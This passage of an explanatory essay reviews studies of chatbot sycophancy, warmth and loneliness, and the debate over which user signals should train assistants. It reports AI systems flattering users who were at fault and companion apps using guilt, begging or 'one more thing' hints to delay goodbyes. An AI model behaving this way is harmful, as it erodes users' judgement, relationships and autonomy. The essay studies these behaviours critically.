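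The researchers then ran three experiments. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute that Reddit readers had decided against them, and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, participants described a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o. The table shows how much the affirming replies changed people's answers compared with the critical ones, in points on seven-point scales:

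| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Rated the reply or replies as good | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would use the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Felt they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

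People therefore preferred the replies that made them less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, about 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one.

The live chat is harder to interpret than the imagined disputes. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore compared an assistant that always approved with one that always condemned, so it can't show how far either moved people from their initial view. The researchers had considered neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval.

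It is also unclear who was at fault in the real conflicts. The researchers asked about ambiguous disputes and screened out 881 of 1,713 recruits, mostly people who could not recall a similar one. If a participant had done nothing wrong, the condemning chatbot gave the worse advice, and any extra willingness to apologise was a harm. This uncertainty doesn't affect the finding about ratings. Participants rated a chatbot that approved of everyone higher than one that approved of no one, so the ratings depended at least partly on the verdict. The 0.46-point difference is modest, but a small preference can change a model a great deal if training rewards it millions of times.

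Participants had trouble noticing the flattery. They called the affirming chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one. In one of the imagined disputes, the effects were stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective. Telling participants that an AI had written the reply lowered their opinion of it but did not make it less persuasive.

People recognize flattery better when they are asked about it directly. In an experiment reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots built to be highly sycophantic as far more sycophantic than restrained ones (d = 2.32). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a flattering chatbot would be higher than one of a restrained chatbot about 95% of the time. These chatbots were extreme, and subtler flattery would be harder to spot. But a company that asked users "did the assistant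 just tell you what you wanted to hear?" might learn something that a thumbs-up doesn't show.

A single conversation also can't show what happens when someone keeps coming back for reassurance. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people who discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic assistant over several weeks. The conversations consistently made them feel good at the time, but participants became no more intellectually humble or connected to the people in their lives, benefits that support from other people usually brings.

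### A month with a warmer chatbot

The appeal of a friendly chatbot might also fade with use. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that made it seek a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings or confiding in them. They made five versions, from very cold to very warm, by adding or subtracting this pattern as the model wrote. This worked better than written instructions because the chatbot kept its manner even when users asked it to change. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British policy.

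After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points, because the warm versions lost 0.17 points per session and the cold ones gained 0.19. At that rate, the gap would have closed after about 11 more sessions. But the warm versions were still ahead when the trial ended, so a company that waited a month before asking users would have made the same choice as one that asked on the first day, though with less confidence.

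Moderate warmth was more popular than extreme warmth. Appeal peaked when the researchers added half of the full pattern (0.5), and they estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, so developers who follow ratings have some reason to make their assistants warmer. The model's sycophancy score also rose with warmth, from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest in laboratory tests, which used a somewhat wider range of settings than the trial.

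Kirk and colleagues interpret their results as showing that wanting separated from liking. They measured wanting by asking people each week whether they felt sad that their conversations were over. The warm versions made people 6 points sadder on average. Sadness rose by about 2 points a week with every version, and slightly faster with the warmer ones. Over the same weeks, people felt less understood by the chatbot.

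However, sadness at the end of a conversation is a conscious feeling, whereas the "wanting" that neuroscientists separate from pleasure can operate unconsciously. Most of the rise also came in the last week, when participants were about to lose a daily paid task as well as a chatbot. The warm versions also left people about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, which is more telling. A single conversation had no such effect a month later.

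The researchers also sorted participants by whether their sadness and liking had risen or fallen over the month:

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Sadness did not rise | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23.0% of people who became sadder while liking the chatbot less as showing signs of dependency. But 68.2% of all participants became sadder and 41.1% came to like the chatbot less, so about 28% would show both by chance if the two trends were unrelated. That is more than the 23.0% observed. For most people, liking and this measure of wanting moved together. The comparison between versions of the chatbot is better evidence, because chance should affect each version equally. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one. Among people who also discussed personal matters, it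 was about one more for every 11.

Warmth raised people's mood slightly after each conversation, by 2.5 points, but this benefit shrank over the month. At the end, the warm and cold groups did not differ in emotional health, and the margin of error was only 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a tiny average effect of warmth. Warmth could still have large effects on a few vulnerable people. The comparison also can't show whether talking to a chatbot affects emotional health, since both groups did so.

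### Time spent and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial of ChatGPT by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

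People who spent more time each day with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier (coefficient 0.03), more emotionally dependent on it (0.10) and spending less time with other people (−0.05), even after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk. Someone who fell out with a friend in the second week might have become lonelier and turned to ChatGPT more, without either causing the other. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, so the result also depends heavily on a few people who talked much longer.

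The random assignments are less informative than they might have been. In the March 2025 version of the paper, people who used a voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, once the figures were adjusted for time spent. But the voices increased that time, from 4.4 minutes a day for text to 6.2 for the expressive voice, and adjusting for something the assignment changed can create differences or hide them. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes the trial as having found no significant effect of the assigned conditions. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the fall may have had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

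In a later experiment, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Kraut and Yang (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). The effect is small, the p-values are not far below 0.05, and participants knew which group they were in.

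Flattery is an unlikely explanation, because 84% of participants said they mostly used AI for productivity. They may have gone back to asking colleagues and friends for help. If so, a person could be right to rate every answer highly and still be lonelier because they asked an AI, and ratings of individual answers would not measure that loneliness.

Apps designed for companionship have produced some of the most favourable results. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion eased loneliness, including over a week of use. It helped more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. People felt better because they felt heard, so their enjoyment here seems to have reflected a real benefit. In a six-week study, students with a wellness companion reported better wellbeing than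 students without one. In another study, texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot, although the two people had briefly met first.

Studies of people who chose a companion for themselves are less encouraging. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes a study in which users valued the emotional support and the chance to practise social situations, but posted more messages showing several kinds of distress. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship to lower wellbeing through less contact with other people. Such studies can't fully separate the app's effect from people's reasons for downloading it. But the favourable experiments were short, and a week is probably not long enough for a chatbot to displace a friendship.

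### Apps that delay a goodbye

An app can also keep people talking without pleasing them. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six companion apps responded when a user tried to leave. In 200 conversations on each app, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply used emotional pressure, for example by making the user feel guilty.

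PolyBuzz did so 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.ai 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The paper's overall figure of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%. Chai's low rate is surprising because in 2023 the company had selected replies for how well they kept users talking. The audit doesn't show whether the apps' behavior came from training, the written personalities of their characters, or something else.

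To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. Another 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, from 0 to 100. In the table, the control reply is a polite goodbye in the live chat and a curt one in the written exchange.

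| Reply to the farewell | Extra time in chat (seconds) | Extra messages | Would stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye (control) | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

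The hint kept people talking six times as long as a polite goodbye did and made them no more likely to say they would quit. When the researchers repeated this comparison with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but did not change enjoyment. A company that tracked conversation length would count the hint as an improvement, and might not learn of its mistake from complaints or cancellations. People disliked begging and grabbing, so those tactics would be easier to catch.

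People spent much of the extra conversation trying to leave. The researchers read 250 of the continued chats, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many did so politely, and one reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

However, the participants said goodbye because the researchers had told them to, not because they had decided to leave, and they had no particular reason to hurry. A single delay of 98 seconds is also minor. It would matter more if it happened every night, but people might learn to ignore the trick once they found that the "one more thing" was never interesting. Only a longer trial on a real app could show whether people learn to ignore it and whether those who say they would quit actually do.

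### Ratings and regret

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations, in which no researcher had set the task, for cases where Claude might weaken users' judgement or their control over their own lives. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes scored a riskier reply above a safer one.

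The paper suggests that users would regret a small but meaningful number of these interactions, but also says that people may have a lasting wish to let someone else decide. A thumbs-up doesn't show which explanation is right. Someone who asks Claude to write every message to their partner may be glad of the help a year later, or may feel that they never learned to speak for themselves. Researchers would have to ask users later, including those who left no rating, since most users never leave one.

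Some users have described their regret without being asked. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects online discussions of ChatGPT's flattery. Some users lost motivation when they realised their confidence had rested on it, and others stopped chatting and used the tool only for practical tasks. One wrote, "Out of loneliness, you begin accepting it." Other users valued the support and wanted to keep it. These accounts show that people can change their minds about praise they once enjoyed, but they can't show how often this happens, because people who post about flattery are hardly typical.

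Asking people how helpful an assistant is, instead of how much they like it, may work without any delay. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found the warm chatbots more likeable than the cold ones but no more helpful, and their judgements of helpfulness stayed steady. People who discussed personal matters liked their chatbot 2 points more than those who discussed policy, but rated it 4 points less helpful. They also finished the month in slightly worse emotional health than the policy group, by 0.06 standard deviations. Their helpfulness ratings therefore matched the later outcome better than their liking ratings did.

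This is only one comparison, and the differences are small. Asking about quality also gave no protection in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, where people rated the affirming replies as better advice. The results may differ because Kirk and colleagues mainly changed the chatbot's manner, while Cheng and colleagues changed its verdict on the user. People can probably tell when a joke hasn't helped them solve a problem, but it is harder to recognise that being told they were right hasn't helped, especially if they still believe they were.

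## Arguments over which signal should govern

Suppose a woman writing a novel tells her AI assistant in January to be blunt about her chapters. Over the next few months, she gives hearts to replies that praise her work and tends to close the app after replies that criticise it. In June she says she wants more encouragement. The developer couldn't decide whether to follow the hearts, the January instruction or the June one by collecting more data, because the question is which ought to count. Some people would follow her reactions and others her stated or considered wishes. Some researchers would also ask how she wants her preferences to change, and others would judge the assistant by the standards of its role.

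### The case for reactions

The practical argument for reactions is that self-reports are sparse, biased and sensitive to wording, as platforms found with their own surveys. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022), many makers of recommender systems gave up on users' ratings because ratings were worse at predicting behaviour. But a test of predicting behaviour favours behavioural data. The sparsity of self-reports is also a better argument for using clicks and viewing time than for using hearts, which users seldom give.

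There is also a moral argument for following reactions, since the developer then doesn't have to decide what is good for the novelist. The novelist may have asked for bluntness because she thinks serious writers are supposed to want it, and her heart reactions may show what she wants more accurately.

Her reactions have several possible explanations. She may close the app after criticism because she dislikes it, because she wants it but finds it hard to take, or because she has gone to revise the chapter. Franklin and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer can't work out from behaviour alone both what people want and how rationally they pursue it. The observer also has to assume something about what counts as acting well.

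The choice rule in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, which is also the most common rule in AI research, shows why. It uses a number, β, for how reliably the novelist picks what she values. If praise is worth 1 to her, criticism is worth 0 and β is 1, she chooses praise 73% of the time. If praise is worth −1, criticism is still worth 0 and β is −1, she tends to choose what she values less, so she again chooses praise 73% of the time. However many choices the developer records, they will fit both accounts equally well. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferring the simpler explanation doesn't solve the problem either.

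A defender of reactions can answer that nobody seriously believes β is negative. People mostly pursue what they want, and interpreting a survey requires a similar assumption, since answering a question is also behaviour. This is a good answer for narrow tasks. Even Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept rewards learned from people's choices for tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to weigh cost against quality. A programmer who keeps a suggested line of code probably wanted it. The answer is much weaker when people have a recurring reason to act against their own aims, as the novelist does whenever a chapter needs rewriting.

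### The case for stated and considered wishes

The novelist can explain, qualify or withdraw her instruction, and she can complain if the assistant ignores it. She can't endorse a pattern of hearts in the same way, and she may not even know that the pattern exists. People also reject some of their own preferences. Franklin and colleagues give the example of people who have racist instincts and wish they didn't. A system that learned from such people's reactions could strengthen those instincts.

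An instruction can still rest on ignorance or haste, so many philosophers give authority to considered wishes instead. This is open to the charge of paternalism, because somebody has to decide which conditions are right for reflection. Franklin and colleagues argue that this decision depends on preferences about preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the emotional parts of their lives, and there is evidence that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones. If the novelist feels most herself at midnight, thrilled with a chapter, a developer who trusts only her judgement at breakfast has decided for her which of her preferences count.

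The charge becomes more serious when a company tries to predict considered wishes. Nobody can interview a fully informed version of the novelist, so the company would have to estimate what she would say. An assistant that acted on that estimate could overrule everything the actual novelist said, and she would have no way to prove the estimate wrong.

A better approach is to improve the conditions in which she decides, but leave the decision to her. The assistant can point out the hole in the plot, suggest that she sleep on it and then do as she asks. She may still choose badly, but defenders of considered wishes can accept this because one reason to care about her wishes is that they are hers. Franklin and colleagues also caution that a weak wish about one's preferences shouldn't automatically override a strong desire. For example, a man who loves celebrity gossip but mildly wishes he didn't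 probably wouldn't want his feed to remove all of it.

It is harder to say when an assistant may hold someone to an earlier wish. If the novelist said in January, "Don't let me talk you out of this until the draft is finished," she gave the assistant a reason to remind her in June. Otherwise, the newer wish should normally replace the older one. But the assistant's replies over those five months may have helped produce her wish for encouragement.

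### When a forecast becomes a way around judgment

People argued about this kind of influence in neuromarketing long before AI assistants. In 2003 Commercial Alert, a consumer advocacy group, asked Emory University to halt its neuromarketing research, which the group described as a search for a "buy button" in the skull. In *Neuroethics of neuromarketing*, Murphy, Illes and Reiner (2008) discussed what they called stealth neuromarketing, methods so effective that consumers wouldn't notice the manipulation.

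Defenders of the field reply that forecasting a choice is very different from controlling it. A company scans a few dozen volunteers and generalises to the public, so it has not read any particular shopper's mind. Its forecasts are only probabilities, and a shopper with a good reason to refuse can still refuse. Marketers can also influence people without their awareness and without scanners. Ferraro and colleagues found in 2009 that people who had repeatedly seen photographs containing Dasani bottled water were much more likely to choose that brand later, even if they hadn't noticed any brands in the pictures.

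These replies are convincing when a company uses scans to choose between finished advertisements. Suppose it has ten, and its brain measure correlates at 0.11 with the public's response, roughly the effect in the pooled analysis of 16 data sets. The highest-scoring advertisement will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on the brain measure, so the company can expect a gain of 1.54 × 0.11, or about 0.17 standard deviations, in the public's response. Everyone then sees the same advertisement, including critics.

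A company can gain much more by continuously optimising on one person than by choosing one message for everyone. In the earlier example of taste, the shared part of people's valuations had a variance of 1 and the individual part a variance of 9. A company with perfect information that chose the best of ten messages for everyone would raise the average valuation by about 1.54. If it chose the best message for each person, the gain would be 1.54 × √10, or about 4.9. No company has perfect information, but the comparison shows how much knowing the individual could add. Some of the individual part is harmless taste, but some may be weakness, such as the novelist's fear that she has no talent. An assistant can also change its approach from day to day, while a finished advertisement stays the same.

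The same sensor can serve both purposes. One jeweller might use an eye-tracking study to arrange a window display. Another might secretly measure how far each customer's pupils widen at each ring and pass the readings to the salesperson about to negotiate the price. The display influences customers in general, but the secret readings give the salesperson an advantage over one customer at the moment that customer has to decide.

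A company bypasses a person's judgment when it uses a forecast to find what will move them, whether or not they have a good reason to be moved. Franklin and colleagues cite a similar test from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who considers an influence manipulative if it does not engage people's capacity for reflective choice. Telling the novelist about a hole in her plot gives her something to think about, whereas praising her just as she is about to leave may keep her in the app without giving her a reason to stay.

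Even defenders of neuromarketing accept that companies publish little about their methods, that many work without an ethics board, and that a cigarette maker could use brain scans to develop a more addictive product. *Choice Hygiene for “Consumer Neuroscientists”?* (2022), written by academics from other fields, is harsher and argues that ethical problems have kept the partnership between science and marketing from succeeding.

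### Preferences about how preferences change

If an assistant can change both the novelist's reactions and her stated wishes, neither will show whether the change was welcome. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, propose that systems should also learn people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. They distinguish four cases:

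| | Likes something | Dislikes something |
|---|---|---|
| Approves of feeling this way | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| Wishes to feel otherwise | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

A click looks the same whether people approve of the pleasure behind it or feel guilty about it. People also have wishes about their future tastes. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out on mushroom dishes. People may also care how their tastes change. The novelist might be glad to learn to enjoy criticism through practice, but object if the assistant taught her this by withholding all warmth until she was grateful for any response.

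The mushroom example shows why Ashton and Franklin are dissatisfied with the penalty on taste shifts that Carroll and colleagues tested. The penalty would discourage a change someone wants as well as one they would resent. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system should instead predict how a recommendation would change a person's preferences and ask for consent before showing it. They compare this with film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content. A system could also show people what it has inferred about them. Someone who had watched several 1970s musicals could confirm a taste for them or tell the system to treat that viewing as an anomaly.

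The proposal includes no experiment and would be hard to carry out. Predicting how a video will change someone is harder than predicting whether they will click on it. A platform can't ask users to consent to hundreds of posts a day, and few people use the controls they already have. Some changes are also hard to consent to in advance because people can't know what the new preference will be like until they have it.

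Ashton and Franklin themselves raise a more fundamental difficulty. A system could first change people's meta-preferences and then change their preferences with their consent. An assistant might persuade the novelist that real artists ignore criticism. Asking about her preferences over meta-preferences would not solve the problem, since the system might influence those too.

They reply that meta-preferences are more stable. A new fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. If so, a developer could at least look for manipulation by recording what new users want to become, randomly assigning them to an assistant trained on reactions or one trained without them, and asking again after six months. If only the users of the reaction-trained assistant had come to want whatever earned that assistant a high score, the developer would have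 good evidence that training had influenced their wishes. It would still have to decide whether the influence was bad, since people's deepest wishes can change for good reasons, for example after a serious illness.

### Standards for the role

Two years later, Ashton and Franklin joined Zhi-Xuan and Carroll in arguing that individual preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when people's wishes drift or adapt to an addictive environment, their later wishes are not necessarily better informed than their earlier ones. An assistant that serves only current wishes may benefit from changing them. It could instead average the novelist's January and June wishes, but someone would have to decide how much weight to give each.

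Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would judge an AI assistant by the standards of its role, as people judge an editor by the standards of editing. A good assistant admits when it is uncertain about what someone wants and doesn't assume that a preference in one setting applies in another. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person understand them without pretending to know which is best. It respects the person's values, which may matter more than an immediate request, and lets those values develop without manipulating them. It also considers other people, so if someone wants to hurt a colleague, it might try to calm them and refuse to help.

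According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, developers already do something like this but call it learning human preferences. They generally ask paid raters how well a reply meets a standard such as helpfulness or truthfulness, which a rater can judge without wanting the reply themselves. Live users who click a heart or thumbs-up aren't asked to apply such a standard. On this view, when OpenAI added thumbs ratings to GPT-4o's reward, it mixed judgements of quality with reports of enjoyment.

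The charge of paternalism comes up again in a different form, because someone has to define a good assistant. Editors' standards come from a large profession, and a writer who finds one editor overbearing can hire another, whereas a few companies write the standards for the most popular assistants. Those standards are also vague on the most important questions. For example, respect for the novelist's values doesn't settle how many times an assistant may tell her that the book isn't ready.

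Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that the people affected should negotiate the standards, and that different systems should have different ones. They don't mean a simple majority vote, since copyright holders might deserve a veto over an assistant that could generate copyrighted stories, even if most users might enjoy it. On questions of harm, developers might give more weight to the people most exposed to it. The standards would govern how the assistant helps and leave most of the aims to the user, so the assistant would still have to learn whether this novelist wants bluntness.

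This removes some of the paternalism, but only if the negotiation takes place, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that even developers with a social mission face market pressure. Even then, developers would still learn the standards from people's judgements. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people judged flattering replies to be better advice, so asking the flattered person "was this good?" instead of "did you like this?" may change little. Developers could instead ask an outsider to read the novelist's chapter and the assistant's comments, since an outsider has less reason to be pleased by undeserved praise.

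### OpenAI's revised Model Spec

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values because instructions don't cover every situation. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) summarises the aim as understanding what people want instead of following their instructions word for word.

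That could justify a good deal of paternalism, which OpenAI tries to prevent. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI rejects both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Its model, GPT, should consider how people might respond to relevant information or a chance to think. GPT can mention that a user might later regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its forecast of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

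This is close to the best defence of considered wishes, since the model may improve the conditions for a decision but must leave the decision to the person. OpenAI's values also resemble the role standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe, although the company sets the boundaries itself. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains why the company's models should follow a chain of command instead of independently pursuing the good of humanity. If OpenAI trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, the company writes, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI avoids some moral decisions this way, but it still makes many when it writes the defaults and limits.

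The revised Spec only partly covers the novelist's case. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users can ask GPT to take a particular perspective, but that GPT should not infer such a request from what it thinks they want to hear. GPT should also use past conversations and memories to understand people's preferences. Five months of hearts are evidence of both the novelist's preferences and what she wants to hear. Her January instruction should carry more weight than the hearts, but her June request is also an instruction.

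OpenAI has also retired most of its detailed guidance on style and wants style to adapt to what people prefer. This is sensible for reply length or bullet points, but warmth is harder to separate from substance. In tests by Kirk and colleagues, the settings that made a chatbot warmer also made it more sycophantic, so a developer that let users' reactions determine only the tone might still change the advice.

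Mowshowitz thinks the answers to many of the new examples are too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. He also objects that OpenAI treated a section on loving humanity as a matter of style and removed it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. It says it is exploring new ways to train them to do so and will share results later. Until then, readers don't know how much weight immediate approval has in training, even though they know how OpenAI wants its models to treat it.

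### Designs for assistants

Asking for ratings later can reduce the influence of immediate approval. Suppose 90% of people like a flattering reply about their business plan when they read it, and 30% like a frank one. A year later, perhaps 40% of those who got the flattering reply and 70% of those who got the frank one are glad of the advice. These figures are invented, but the order could plausibly reverse because people would know by then how the business had done.

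Waiting before asking people what they prefer is not enough if they learn nothing in the meantime. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people still found the warm chatbots more appealing at the end. A developer should therefore ask after an outcome, such as the novelist hearing back from a publisher. Developers of programming assistants can get similar feedback with little effort, because a programmer who deletes code after running it has given a delayed verdict.

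Delay also makes it harder to know which reply deserves the credit. Meta already had this problem with hearts, and a rating a year later could refer to hundreds of replies. Developers can avoid this by using late ratings to compare versions of an assistant rather than to score single replies. If 5,000 users of each version answer, the difference between the two percentages has a margin of error of about 2 points. At a 1% response rate, the developer would need to ask 500,000 users of each version. A large company could do this, but the users who answered might differ from those who had given up on the assistant.

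Another design is to ask people for their goals in advance. The novelist might ask for the three weakest passages in a chapter, and a separate judge could score the reply on whether it found them, so her heart rate would not affect the score. In the closest test so far, the news experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, recommendations based on people's ideal preferences left readers feeling better off, although fewer chose to read the articles. Popowski and colleagues' work on Bluesky suggests that an interview can help people describe what they want.

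Goals set in advance could go wrong in at least two ways. An assistant rewarded for meeting goals might steer people towards easy ones, so it shouldn't help set the goals the developer scores it on. People also change their minds, sometimes because they have learned something, so the novelist should be able to revise her goal at any time. When she does, the assistant could remind her of the old goal so that she can choose between the two.

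Developers can also use reactions to find faults without rewarding the model for getting good reactions. For example, if many users gave a thumbs-down to answers about tax, someone would read the conversations and check the facts. The fix would then depend on what was wrong with the answers.

Developers won't find flattery that people enjoy by looking at thumbs-downs, so they should also investigate sudden rises in approval. The good ratings for OpenAI's April 2025 update, for example, could have been a reason to look for sycophancy. Developers could catch a change such as the rise in goodbyes from Meta's chatbot by counting how often the behavior occurs. But these checks don't help much if the company then releases whichever version gets the most thumbs-ups.

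### What the law requires

Franklin and colleagues quote the 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act, which would have banned systems that used subliminal techniques in order to distort people's behaviour in a way that caused physical or psychological harm. The final ban, which has applied since February 2025, also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and it applies even if distorting behaviour is an effect of the system rather than its objective.

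The other conditions are hard to meet. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A companion app that delays a goodbye by 98 seconds would probably not meet the test, but an assistant that deceived a patient into giving up essential medicine might. It is less clear how the word "purposefully" applies when a model learned a tactic from users' reactions and nobody at the company intended it.

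The Act also bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, and whoever uses such a system must tell the people exposed to it. These rules apply to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so they would cover an app that detected boredom through a phone's camera but not one that inferred it from clicks.

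EU data protection law has no separate category for neural data, although it gives extra protection to health data. Colorado added neural data to its privacy law in 2024 and requires consent for its use, but only if a company uses the data, or intends to, to identify people, so much neuromarketing may fall outside the law. California also treats neural data as sensitive and lets consumers limit how companies use it. Its definition covers measurements of brain or other nervous system activity, but excludes anything a company infers from other kinds of information. These protections would apply if a company learned of the novelist's insecurity from electrodes on her head, but not if it inferred the same thing from her hearts, even if it used the knowledge in the same way to keep her talking.
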